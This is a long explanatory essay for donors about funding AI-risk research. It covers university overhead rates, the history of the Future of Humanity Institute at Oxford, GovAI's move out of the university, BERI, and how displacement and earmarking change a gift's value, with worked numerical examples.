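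Congress told the main science agencies to keep using negotiated overhead rates; APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026) collects the provisions. As a result, the Department of Energy withdrew its overhead caps, including a separate one for non-profits, according to its *PF 2026-30 Indirect Cost Rates, Policy Flashes and Financial Assistance Letter* (2026).

In May 2026 the White House budget office (OMB) proposed milder rules for federal grants, which would leave the negotiation of overhead rates alone but give preference to applicants with lower rates, all else being equal. The Education Department wants the power to favour applicants who agree to charge less than their negotiated rate, or nothing, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Understanding Proposed Changes to Federal Grantmaking Requirements* (2026). Other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Energy, have sought to adopt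 parts of the OMB proposal, according to a coalition letter reported in Knott's *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026).

Congress has barred OMB from finalising its rule before 11 December 2026. The Senate's spending bills for 2027 would keep the negotiated rates of 2024 but would not block the rule, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate's spending committee, wants to extend the ban through another temporary funding law, and Democrats will push for the same (Quinn, 2026, *Collins Supports Blocking OMB Grant Rule, Even if Not in Bills*). So a general 15% cap looks unlikely for now, but universities may face more pressure to advertise low rates.

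This matters to private donors because federal overhead payments help to maintain the buildings and offices used by researchers whose foundation grants pay 10% overhead. A university that lost much of that federal income would probably ask private donors to pay more. Foundations' low rates have also been used to argue for cutting federal rates. In 2017 the first Trump administration proposed capping NIH's overhead rate at 10%, partly to bring it closer to what private foundations pay, according to the court opinion quoted in Law&Crime's *Trump admin cannot strip billions in funding from NIH research grants*. Congress rejected the cap.

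### Should donors cap overhead?

Donors who cap overhead think it does nothing for their project, and for AI-risk research they have a fairly good case. A university's negotiated rate reflects its average cost of research, including clean rooms, hazardous waste disposal and advanced imaging. A philosopher or an AI-policy researcher needs a desk and a computer. If the desk is already there, one more researcher may add only a few thousand dollars in overhead, and a 62% charge on their salary would mostly pay for other things. The case is weaker for a group that runs large experiments on the university's own computers.

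Some evidence suggests that universities can do the same research for less. In 1996 the government introduced accounting standards that made universities separate direct from indirect costs consistently and limited what they could claim. Anthony Le of the University of Chicago and coauthors found that research costs then fell with no observable change in publications or patents, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How to Make Federal Grant Money Go Further*. Publications and patents are crude measures, but the result suggests that some of the money had bought very little. It doesn't show that a flat cap would work as well, since a flat cap affects careful and wasteful universities alike, and Le thinks the savings came mainly from NIH getting better at screening out wasteful applications.

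Universities reply that the costs are real and somebody has to pay them. The $1 million grant at 10% covers $909,000 of direct costs and $91,000 of overhead. MIT's federal rate would bring in $564,000 on the same direct costs. If that rate is a fair measure of the overhead cost, the university has to find the remaining $473,000 elsewhere. The rate surely overstates the cost of adding one researcher to an existing office. But a university that takes many such grants eventually needs another building and more accountants, and then the shortfall on each is much closer to $473,000.

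For a donor who cares only about AI risk, that shortfall is partly a benefit. If the university covers it with money that would otherwise have gone to, say, the chemistry department, the donor has in effect obtained a matching grant. The donor can lose this benefit if the university limits how many such grants an institute may accept, or recovers the money from the institute another way.

An institute can easily recover overhead in another way, by listing an administrator, office space and computer support as direct costs of the project. Some foundations openly allow this. The Grable Foundation, for example, refused any percentage for overhead but would consider administrative expenses that the budget listed and justified, according to Carnegie Mellon's list. This at least lets the donor see what the money pays for. American university associations have proposed something similar for federal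 grants, according to Zhang (2026), in *Congress Pushes Back on Trump Indirect Cost Caps*. Under the proposal, universities would calculate most support costs project by project, in dollars, and limit general costs such as human resources to 15% of the award. The stated overhead percentage could then fall a long way without any reduction in the university's spending.

Caps do more harm at an independent non-profit, which has no tuition fees or federal grants to cover the shortfall. Hewlett warns of a "starvation cycle", in which charities submit unrealistically low overhead figures because they expect funders to refuse the true ones, and funders then believe those figures. A charity might go without a competent finance manager, for example, leaving its researchers to do the accounts. A donor who forces the rate down this way can easily lose more research time than the cap saves. This may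 be why Coefficient and Hewlett are more lenient with non-profits than with universities.

### Overhead in an independent non-profit

An independent non-profit usually charges no overhead percentage on an unrestricted gift, because there is no separate project to charge it to, but it still has to pay overhead costs such as rent. Hewlett's overhead policy does not apply to general operating support.

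Suppose a charity spends $2 million a year, including $1.3 million on researchers' pay, travel and computing. The rest goes on shared costs: $180,000 for its office, $220,000 for accounts, payroll and legal advice, $150,000 for fundraising and $150,000 for a director who does no research. These shared costs are 35% of the total. They are also 54% of direct costs, not far below the University of California's average. The charity could have these costs and still truthfully tell donors that it takes no percentage from their gifts.

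If most of the charity's money came from project grants with a 15% limit on overhead, those grants would cover at most $195,000 of the $700,000 in overhead. The charity would have to list the other $505,000 as direct costs or find unrestricted gifts to cover it. An unrestricted donation may therefore pay for overhead that larger funders have refused to cover.

Fundraising makes overhead particularly hard to compare. A university has a central fundraising office, and federal rules exclude the cost of fundraising campaigns from the negotiated rate. A charity has to raise its whole budget, and much of the cost may be recorded as part of the director's salary. Overhead rates also don't measure the effects of slow administration, which seriously hindered FHI at Oxford.

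New groups often have an additional overhead cost. A group without charitable status can work through a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives donations and handles the accounts for the group, usually for a fee. Coefficient Giving suggests this to new organisations. If the sponsor takes 8% of a $1 million donation, $920,000 reaches the group. If the group's own shared costs equal 15% of its direct costs, $800,000 is left for research. The sponsor may still be good value, because a three-person group could easily spend more than the fee on setting up its own payroll and audit.

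A lower stated rate can therefore leave less money for research. Suppose a charity charges overhead at 10% of direct costs on a $1 million grant, and counts $120,000 for rent and an office manager among those direct costs. That leaves $789,000 for research. A university that charges 20% and pays for those things out of overhead leaves $833,000.

A donor should base the formula's h on the shared costs that the gift will pay for, wherever they appear in the budget. The $2 million charity has an average rate of 54%, but its next researcher might need only a desk and a little more payroll work, perhaps $10,000 on top of $100,000 of direct costs. If the gift pays for that researcher, h is 10%. If it covers a shortfall in rent, the donor is paying for the existing researchers' overhead and should expect no new hire.

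### Questions to ask

The most useful thing a donor can request from either kind of organisation is a budget for the donation itself, showing how much will go on researchers' pay and research expenses and how much on everything else. Some further questions for a university institute:

- Will the university treat the money as a gift or as a sponsored project, and would the reports or conditions I want change that?
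- What do the university, the department and the laboratory each take? Is each charge a percentage of the total or of direct costs, and does it apply to computing and equipment?
- Will the university waive its standard rate? If so, who covers the difference, and does that limit how many donations like mine the institute can accept?
- Which administrators, offices and services will the institute charge to the donation as direct costs?

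And for an independent non-profit:

- What did you spend last year on rent, accounts, management and fundraising, and how much would each rise if you hired one more researcher?
- Does a fiscal sponsor or any other intermediary take a fee before the money reaches you?
- Which shared costs do your restricted grants leave unpaid, and would you use my gift to cover them?

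## Whether the organisation can spend the money

The formula multiplies what remains of the donation after overhead by s, the share that becomes research within the period the donor cares about. Suppose a donor cares about the next three years and gives $300,000 for a three-year post. If the organisation fills the post in three months, 33 of the 36 months fall within the period and s is 92%. If it takes nine months, s is 75%. The extra six months reduce the amount of research by as much as raising the overhead rate from 10% to 34% would, but the delay would not appear in any budget.

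If the organisation can't hire anyone, s may be close to zero. The best-documented example in this field is FHI's last years, when the institute had more money than ever but could not get permission to use it.

### FHI's largest grant

In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Its income rose sharply after 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report (Sandberg 2024), lists two major grants from Open Philanthropy, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second was about three times the total FHI had received between 2005 and 2016 from its founding benefactor's school at Oxford, an insurer and private donors.

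The 2018 money was mainly for a training programme for young researchers, for biosecurity and for work on AI governance. Any small institute would have found it hard to spend this much. Over three years, £13.3 million would employ about 44 people at a time, even at £100,000 per researcher-year, which is well above FHI's 2014 figure of £77,000. FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, and other funders were paying for some of them.

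The Faculty of Philosophy had few administrators to handle appointments. According to Sandberg, FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. It also had to keep to Oxford's pay scales.

Small grants were delayed too. FHI's staff once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into their account, after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes per email, that is about 26 hours of work. If an administrator costs £20 an hour, the emails cost about £500, which is a tenth of a £5,000 grant but only about 0.05% of a £1 million grant, though the delay probably mattered more than the labour.

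The Faculty's 2020 freeze on hiring and fundraising was especially damaging because FHI employed people on two- or three-year contracts and, by Sandberg's rough estimate, offered extensions to only about 30% of them. At that rate, an institute of 40 people that can't replace anyone shrinks to 12 within three years. The journalist Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level by June 2022.

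The freeze had exceptions. The university occasionally agreed to a hire after negotiation, and Open Philanthropy made another grant of $3.1 million through Oxford in 2021 for early-career researchers. But in late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

Oxford's procedures also stopped some money from arriving at all. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for the expansion, but it never happened. Ough reports that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

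### The unspent money

Sandberg writes that a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent, and blames the Faculty's limited capacity and its hiring freezes. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, the award was for "up to" £13,428,434 over three years. By January 2021 the funder had committed $12,250,810, roughly 70% of the maximum at the exchange rates of the time, and the rest depended on successful hiring. Sandberg's account therefore doesn't mean that Oxford was left holding most of the £13 million.

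So some of the unspent money probably never left Open Philanthropy, which could use it for other grants. There seems to be no public account of what happened to any money that Oxford received but FHI did not use. Returning unspent money to a funder with similar aims only delays its use, which is much better for a donor than having the university keep it for other purposes.

### Oxford's reasons and FHI's mistakes

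Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. In a public statement, it said it regularly considers the best structures for its research, decided to close the institute after doing so, and recognises FHI's important contribution. Bostrom told Ough that the university said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. The philosopher who chaired the Faculty from 2018 declined to comment. Almost all the detail therefore comes from former FHI staff, who mostly believe that the Faculty wanted to throttle them. Ough's magazine also receives funding from Coefficient Giving, FHI's former main funder.

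Even so, those former staff describe plenty of their own mistakes. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and managed its growth badly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former manager, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". For example, staff travelled without filing risk assessments, and FHI once forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card and left the Faculty with the bill.

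Some of the trouble concerned the institute's leadership. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the training programme, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated poorly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. FHI had also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff said was badly received. This suggests that a large donor's support can make a host university less cooperative.

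In January 2023 Oxford suspended Bostrom, FHI's director, while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996, for which he had just apologised. It concluded in August that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere. During those months Oxford would discuss FHI's future only with Bostrom, but it had forbidden him to contact his staff.

The Faculty's rules can't be the whole explanation. The Global Priorities Institute, another new centre for big-picture research, belonged to the same Faculty and outlasted FHI. Ough describes it as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that two institutes with the same host can have very different values of s.

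A donor considering a university institute should therefore talk to the head of the department as well as the institute's director. The donor can ask how many people the institute hired last year, how long each appointment took from advertisement to first day, and whether the department wants the institute to grow. FHI had become larger than the Faculty that housed it, and philosophers were a minority of its staff. A department in that position has little reason to process another twenty appointments.

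### Leaving the university

One of FHI's teams escaped the freeze by leaving Oxford. Allan Dafoe set up a programme on AI governance at FHI in 2017, and it became the institute's largest team. In 2021 it became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

Sandberg says the team left to escape the Faculty's restrictions. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* gives a more specific reason. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had offered Dafoe a senior job, but Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status at Oxford depended on his post there. The group had already considered setting up a non-profit, partly because administrative overhead would be much lower, and most of its members worked outside Oxford anyway. The two accounts are compatible, since the job offer may have determined only when the team left.

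GovAI's transition took several months, and its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, called managing it the group's main priority for the year. GovAI raised $3.8 million for the following years and arranged for the Centre for Effective Altruism to be its fiscal sponsor. Garfinkel reported more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and starting new programmes, including conferences and research prizes. The team kept publishing throughout. It moved from Oxford to a new London office in June 2025 and still studies AI policy.

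GovAI grew after it left its university, while FHI stayed and shrank. This is encouraging for teams that want to leave, but GovAI also had willing funders and worked on a subject that governments were becoming much more interested in. A team without those advantages could spend a year moving and end up with less money than before.

Leaving a university also gets harder with time. FHI's senior staff discussed leaving Oxford, joining one of its colleges or transferring to the Faculty of Physics, but they valued the Oxford name and none of the plans worked out. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. By the time the university closed FHI, many of the people who could have started a successor had left.

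### Charities that hire and buy for academics

A research group can also stay at its university and have an outside charity do some of its spending. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) exists largely to provide this service. Its founder, Andrew Critch, asked for $50,000 in early 2017 and received $14,838, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017). The idea was that a charity outside any university could act faster than a university and help several universities at once.

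BERI gives academics services they would struggle to get through their own administrators. It buys equipment, software and food, pays for travel and hires experts. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine-learning engineers for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. It later gave $1,126,160 for the centre's work, including a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to help run it.

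BERI was working with 37 university groups in January 2024. It says on its website that it has supported more than 150 groups and projects and spent over $33 million since 2017. Those totals overstate its help to university groups, because BERI is also a fiscal sponsor for projects outside universities. In 2023 these included MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI-safety research with experienced mentors. BERI spent money about as fast as it received it that year, taking in $7.27 million and spending $6.95 million, according to Cause IQ's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

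The value of s can therefore differ between two gifts to the same research group. If a professor needs an engineer or a server, a gift through BERI may provide one sooner. But only the university can create an academic post, admit a doctoral student or renew a contract. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* reports that in November 2021, during FHI's freeze, Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 for the institute's administration through an outside charity, Effective Ventures. The grant could pay for some of the paperwork, but FHI still needed the Faculty's permission to replace its researchers.

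### How independent non-profits get into trouble

A non-profit doesn't need a faculty's approval to hire, but it can still take in money faster than it spends it. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had income of $13.6 million in 2024 and expenses of $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Dividing expenses by income gives 60%, but this may understate s, because American charities often record the whole of a multi-year grant as income in the year the funder promises it. One year's surplus may therefore be money for salaries in the next two years. A donor should compare several years and ask how much of the reserve is already assigned to particular posts.

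Dependence on a single funder is a more serious danger. In the summer of 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give a great deal to projects on the long-term future, and many people who shared a building with FHI were travelling to see him in the Bahamas. His companies collapsed that autumn and turned out to have defrauded their customers. Groups that had received his money had to worry about both returning and replacing it.

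The collapse also damaged Effective Ventures, the charity that had handled FHI's administration grant and was the legal home of many related projects, including GovAI. Effective Ventures agreed to pay about $27 million to the estate of Bankman-Fried's bankrupt exchange, and in December 2023 it announced it would move its projects into separate organisations. So a team that leaves a university for a fiscal sponsor may have to move again.

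Having several funders helps, but less than the number of funders suggests. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, obtained over $30 million of commitments in 2025 from several sources, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, dozens of charities would seek replacement money from the same few donors at once.

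A non-profit can also survive but spend its money on something its donors did not expect. MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, spent most of its history on the mathematics of aligning advanced AI. In 2020 it said that the research programme it had begun three years earlier had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over technical research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Its best-known product since then is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book for general readers by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

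MIRI was open about this and had a reason for it, and many of its donors probably agreed. But an unrestricted gift from 2019 that was still in reserve in 2024 would have paid for a different kind of work than the donor had in mind. A donor who counts only technical research loses that part of s, while one who thinks MIRI judged the situation correctly should be glad that it could redirect the money.

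Smaller shifts are common. According to its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit that works to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, intended to devote most of that year's research to experiments on language models that outsiders could easily assess, hoping to build a reputation among AI companies and government institutes. A donor who had given to support more abstract work would want to know this before giving again.

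Fast growth can also lower the value of the money an organisation spends. FHI is the clearest documented case. Sandberg thinks it kept the informal habits of a small group for too long and never found a good way to introduce more structure. Those problems had little to do with Oxford's rules, and a non-profit that triples in size could easily have them too. If a charity fills posts quickly by accepting weaker candidates, s rises and q falls. A donor who checks only whether the money was spent will mistake that for success.

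### The Resolution grant

The $160 million grant to Resolution is the largest current test of how fast a new non-profit can spend money well. Resolution started in June 2026, and Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported the grant in the second week of July. Resolution says Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant only six weeks after their first conversation and will be its sole funder at first. Resolution hopes to raise money from other sources once it has shown results.

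Resolution has some advantages over FHI in 2018. It can set its own salaries, which it describes as well above the norm at non-profits and universities, though it won't match the equity AI companies offer. It also plans to buy a lot of computing power to run experiments and to have AI systems do part of the reasoning. An organisation can buy computing power much faster than it can recruit good theorists. If AI systems take over more of the work, s will depend less on how many people an organisation can hire than it did for FHI.

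About a third of the grant, $52 million, depends on hiring and computing needs. Open Philanthropy had still not committed a similar share of FHI's 2018 award by January 2021. Holding back that part of the award limited how much money could sit unspent at FHI, but the condition on hiring did not make the Faculty hire faster.

Resolution's announcement gives no hiring targets. If a funder releases money only when headcount reaches a set level, managers have a reason to hire people they would otherwise reject. It would be safer to release the money when the organisation has made an offer to someone whose work the funder has been able to assess.

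### Instalments and the right to move a grant

Donors with much less money can use similar safeguards. Suppose someone gives a university institute $1 million to spend evenly over three years, and there is a 30% chance that the host freezes spending after the first year. If the donor pays everything at the start and can't recover it, the expected value of s is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × ⅓, or 80%. If the donor pays yearly, they keep two-thirds of the money if spending is frozen. Even if they later put that money to a use worth only half as much, the expected value rises to 90%.

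Paying in instalments can also make recruitment harder, because an institute that is sure of only one year's money may offer only one-year contracts, which good candidates often refuse. If the researchers it attracts are 10% less productive, the 90% falls to 81% and the donor has gained almost nothing. Sandberg concluded from FHI's experience that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. A sensible compromise is to promise the full three years in writing, pay annually, and list the few events that would end the payments, such as a hiring freeze of more than six months.

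The agreement should also cover what happens if the team moves. The university holds the money, so researchers who leave have no automatic right to take what remains. American universities already have procedures for such transfers, because professors who change jobs can often take a federal grant with them if the agency and the old university agree. A private donor can ask the university to agree in advance that, if the named researchers leave, it will transfer any unspent money to their new institution or to a charity the donor has named. Naming another charity is better than asking for the money back, because a right to a refund can cause problems for a donor who claims a tax deduction.

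A non-profit needs a slightly different clause, because its purpose can change even if all its staff stay. The donor might ask the charity to give notice before spending the gift on anything other than research, and to transfer any unspent money to a similar group if it closes. A clause that was too broad would have stopped MIRI from acting on its own conclusions, which some donors would regret.

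Someone giving $10,000 usually can't negotiate any of this. But they can wait until the organisation has found someone to hire and needs only the salary, which removes most of the uncertainty about s. The drawback is that an organisation with a strong candidate ready to start may well find the money elsewhere.

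## What would have happened without the gift, and what earmarking changes

If another funder would have paid for a hire, a donor who pays first only frees that funder's money for something else. In the formula, d is the share of the gift that displaces other money in this way, and v is the value of a displaced dollar compared with a dollar spent here.

### Whose money the gift replaces

A gift to a university may replace the university's own spending. American universities spent $30.2 billion of their own funds on research in the 2024 fiscal year, 26% of all university research spending, according to the AAU, an association of research universities. If a donor pays for AI research, the university can put less of its own money into it, and ordinary accounting rules make this easy. Brown University's *Restricted Funds Management Policy* requires departments to use up a restricted gift before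 spending unrestricted money on the same purpose. Under the University of Pennsylvania's *1118 Restricted and Unrestricted Gifts* (2012), a school that has already spent unrestricted money on something a restricted gift could have covered should reimburse itself from the gift.

Suppose a department pays a lecturer $150,000 a year to study AI safety, and a donor gives $150,000 for AI-safety research. The department can charge the lecturer's salary to the gift and spend the $150,000 it saves on ancient philosophy. The whole gift would then go to AI safety, as the donor asked, but the university would do no more AI-safety research than before.

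A gift can also replace a public grant, because a researcher with private money may not apply for one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's manager, told potential donors in 2013 that FHI could usually get grants for something reasonably close to what it wanted to do. He was therefore reluctant to see too much money diverted to FHI from groups with fewer sources of income. His reasoning favours giving to independent non-profits that can't apply for the same grants.

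Displacement is hardest to avoid when a large philanthropist fills whatever gap remains in a budget. *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022), a paper for the donor-advice charity Founders Pledge, gives the example of a charity that can use $100 and a rich benefactor who will top it up to that amount. If someone else gives $50, the charity still ends up with $100 and the benefactor has $50 left over, so the small donor has in effect paid for whatever the benefactor spends that $50 on next.

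In practice, as Flynn-Do acknowledges, funders disagree about what is worth funding, know about different projects and don't always respond when someone else has paid. Some won't cover a group's whole budget, so an outside donation can lead them to give more. *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes how the Survival and Flourishing Fund pledges to match outside donations at a set rate, up to a limit, partly so that other donors have a say in how much a group receives. If the fund adds $2 for every outside dollar, a $10,000 donation brings in another $20,000, unless other donors would have used up the pledge anyway.

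### What displaced money is worth

GiveWell, which recommends global-health charities, has had to value other funders' money for years. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on pills and thereby causes a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government would otherwise have saved 250 with its $5,000.

GiveWell used to divide the full $10,000 spent by the charity and the government by the 1,000 lives saved, which gives $10 per life. Later it counted the government's $5,000 at half its face value, because the government's alternative use of the money was half as effective, and got $7.50 per life. It now counts only the charity's $5,000 as the cost and subtracts the 250 lives the government would have saved anyway, so the charity saves 750 lives at about $6.67 each. This last method correctly compares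 what happens with the gift to what would have happened without it.

The formula gives the same answer if attracted money counts as negative displacement. Each dollar from the charity attracts another dollar, so d is −1. The government's alternative was half as good, so v is 0.5, and the factor 1 − d(1 − v) comes to 1.5. The programme saves one life per $10, so the charity's $5,000 saves $5,000 × 1.5 ÷ $10 = 750 lives.

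This makes matching offers look less generous. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably give unclaimed money to similar groups, so v is high for its money. If v is 0.8, the $20,000 match in the earlier example adds only $4,000 in value to the donor's own $10,000, and if v is 1, a match of any size adds nothing.

GiveWell's *The fungibility question* shows how much displacement can matter by comparing the same malaria programme in two places. GiveWell thinks the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay if it didn't is 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. It values the displaced money at about 14% of what the programme achieves. Displacement therefore multiplies the value of a dollar by 0.83 in Sokoto and 0.44 in Togo, which alone makes a dollar in Togo worth just over half as much as one in Sokoto.

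GiveWell staff have called their estimates of how likely a programme is to be funded without GiveWell "necessarily subjective guesses", though GiveWell has sometimes checked whether programmes it declined got funded anyway. An AI-safety donor can do something similar by asking what happened to the last few posts an organisation couldn't afford, and to the people it wanted to hire for them.

The value of displaced money also changes as funders grow. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, GiveWell lowered its threshold in 2026 from eight times its benchmark to six. Suppose a donor pays for a programme worth 12 times the benchmark that GiveWell would otherwise have funded. If GiveWell spends the displaced money on something that just meets its threshold, the change lowers v from two-thirds to one-half.

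Something similar may be happening in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving is short of staff time rather than money. If a donor saves it $100,000, that money may sit unspent until it has hired more grantmakers, which makes v low. If Coefficient already funds a group and wants it to grow, d is probably high as well. With d at 0.8 and v at 0.3, the factor is 0.44. A group that Coefficient's staff have had no time to examine might have a d of only 0.1, which gives a factor of 0.93. These are guesses, but they suggest that a small donor could do twice as much good by giving to the less familiar group, provided its research is of similar quality.

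### How universities respond to outside money

Most of the evidence on universities concerns American government grants. Ehrenberg, Rees and Brewer (1993), in *How Would Universities Respond to Increased Federal Support for Graduate Students?*, estimated that for every 100 extra science and engineering students with outside funding, universities paid for 22 or 23 fewer from their own funds. That implies a d of a little over 0.2. The true figure may be lower, because the data record only each student's main source of support. A student who keeps a $15,000 tuition waiver and gains a $16,000 federal fellowship counts as a loss of university support, although the university still waives the tuition.

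Connolly (1997), in *Does external funding of academic research crowd out institutional support?*, found that outside research money and universities' own research money each increased the other over time, perhaps because each is a sign of good research.

Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood (2009), in *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D*, estimated that an extra federal dollar for the life sciences brought in 33 cents from states and private sources. A later version of the estimate was 26 cents. The effect was larger at lower-ranked universities, where a grant is probably a stronger signal to other funders. According to Picker, in *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R and D*, the data covered 272 universities over nearly a decade, and earlier studies had found only about eight cents.

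*The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) has the most detailed figures. It followed 3,460 university fields (roughly, departments) from 2010 to 2014 and found that a 1% rise in a field's federal funding was associated with a 0.41% rise in its funding from non-profits. Non-profits supplied only 5–6% of research money and the federal government 63%, so at those averages an extra federal dollar was associated with only three or four cents more from non-profits.

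In mathematics and computer science, where much AI-safety research takes place, Lanahan and colleagues found no reliable effect overall. But in the quarter of those fields that spent the most on research, 1% more federal money went with 1.06% more from non-profits. They left out universities' own funds and don't claim that federal money caused the increases. A department that becomes fashionable may attract all kinds of funders at once.

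Individual donors can also react to research grants. Gannaway, Heutel and Price (2023), in *Research Grants Crowding out and Crowding in Donations to Higher Education*, studied every private donation to one large public university from 1938 to 2012. Grants from the National Science Foundation increased the number of donations but reduced their average size.

Researchers who miss out on one grant often find another. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used all applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000, and estimated the effect of winning from the sharp change in applicants' chances around the funding cutoff. Winning a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over five years, probably in part because many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. A working version of the paper reports that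 24% of applications that missed the cutoff eventually got the same grant, usually after revision.

So d may be very high for biomedical scientists with many possible funders. It was surely lower for a philosopher studying AI risk in 2011, when hardly anyone else would fund the work. A well-known machine-learning professor who turns to AI safety in 2026 is probably closer to the biomedical case.

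For a university's own money, these studies suggest a d between zero and about 0.25. A private donor can't count on attracting the 33 cents, because a federal grant shows that experts have compared the proposal with many others, while a gift from an admirer is much weaker evidence of quality.

### How charities respond

The evidence on charities appears contradictory. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne followed more than 8,000 charities and found that each dollar of government grants crowded out about 72 cents of other income. This happened mainly because charities with a grant did less fundraising, not necessarily because donors lost interest.

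Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2013), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, studied British charities that had applied for lottery grants and found that the grants did not crowd out other income overall. They compared winners and losers with the same formal score, where the final choice was close to random. Grants helped small charities survive longer and even attract other income. According to Andreoni and colleagues, the effect may also have been stronger when the grant was seed funding.

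Most AI-risk non-profits are small and young, so the lottery results are probably the better guide for them. Even where a gift reduces fundraising, the time saved partly offsets the lost income. For example, a director who spent a third of the year writing applications could spend that time supervising researchers, a benefit that income figures don't include.

Walsh (2025), in *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, studied 567 unrestricted gifts from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, which averaged $8.4 million. Compared with similar charities, the recipients took in further donations worth 64% of the gift within two years. For a donor to AI safety, the value of this effect depends on what would otherwise have happened to the extra money. It is nearly all gain if the other donors would have spent it on themselves, but hardly any if they would have given it to another AI-safety organization,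 such as Redwood Research.

### The institute's own free money

A donor who fears that an organisation will spend a gift on other subjects can earmark it for AI-risk research. But the organisation can then move its own unrestricted money from that research to other work. This is called fungibility, and it differs from displacement, in which other funders move their money.

Suppose an institute has $1 million it can spend on any subject, and it spends $400,000 on AI and $600,000 on other subjects. A donor adds $100,000 earmarked for AI.

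| The institute's response | AI | Other subjects | Extra spending on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It moves nothing | $500,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| It keeps its proportions | $440,000 | $660,000 | $40,000 |
| It shifts its own money away in full | $400,000 | $700,000 | nothing |

The institute complies with the earmark in all three cases because it always spends at least $100,000 on AI. At $100,000 per researcher-year, the donation adds a full year of AI research, two-fifths of a year, or none.

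If the institute keeps its proportions, the earmark makes no difference, because an unrestricted $100,000 would also have added $40,000 to AI. In the last case, the institute has decided to spend $400,000 on AI whatever its income, so an unrestricted gift would have added nothing either. As long as the institute's priorities stay the same, then, an earmarked gift adds at least as much to AI spending as an unrestricted one.

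The middle row is a reasonable starting guess for an institute that covers several subjects. Walsh found that Scott's recipients gave away 26% of their new spending as grants and spent the rest in roughly the same proportions as before. This suggests that managers tend to expand what they already do, although those gifts were unrestricted.

The money that the institute shifts to other research may still fund work the donor values. If the institute spends the extra $60,000 on pandemic research, and the donor values that research a quarter as much as AI-risk research, the gift is worth $55,000 of AI-risk research to the donor rather than $40,000.

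### When an earmark binds

An earmark changes how much an organisation spends on a purpose only if it would otherwise have spent less than the earmarked sum on that purpose from its unrestricted money. That unrestricted money should include the gift itself, because a gift without an earmark would also have raised the AI budget. With an unrestricted gift of $100,000, the institute would have spent $440,000 on AI, far more than the earmark requires, so earmarking the gift doesn't change the institute's AI spending.

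A much larger earmarked gift would raise AI spending by more than an unrestricted gift of the same size. If the donor gives $1 million for AI, the institute's budget rises to $2 million. The institute would like to spend 40% of that, or $800,000, on AI, but the earmark forces it to spend $1 million. AI spending rises by $600,000, compared with $400,000 if the gift were unrestricted. With these proportions, the earmark changes AI spending only if the gift is larger than about $667,000.

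An institute can offset an earmarked gift only by shifting money it is free to redirect. *Cost effectiveness of restricted donations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes this limit in a simple model. If grants that the institute can't redirect pay for all of its AI work, the whole earmarked gift adds to spending on that work. FHI got only about 20% of its money from philanthropists in 2013, so it had much less room to offset an earmark than if it could have redirected its whole budget.

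Fungibility also depends on time. An institute that has promised salaries to its existing staff for the next two years can't easily move that money when a gift arrives. It can do so later by replacing a departing AI researcher with someone who studies pandemics. A donor who checks after six months may conclude too early that the gift increased total spending on AI-risk research.

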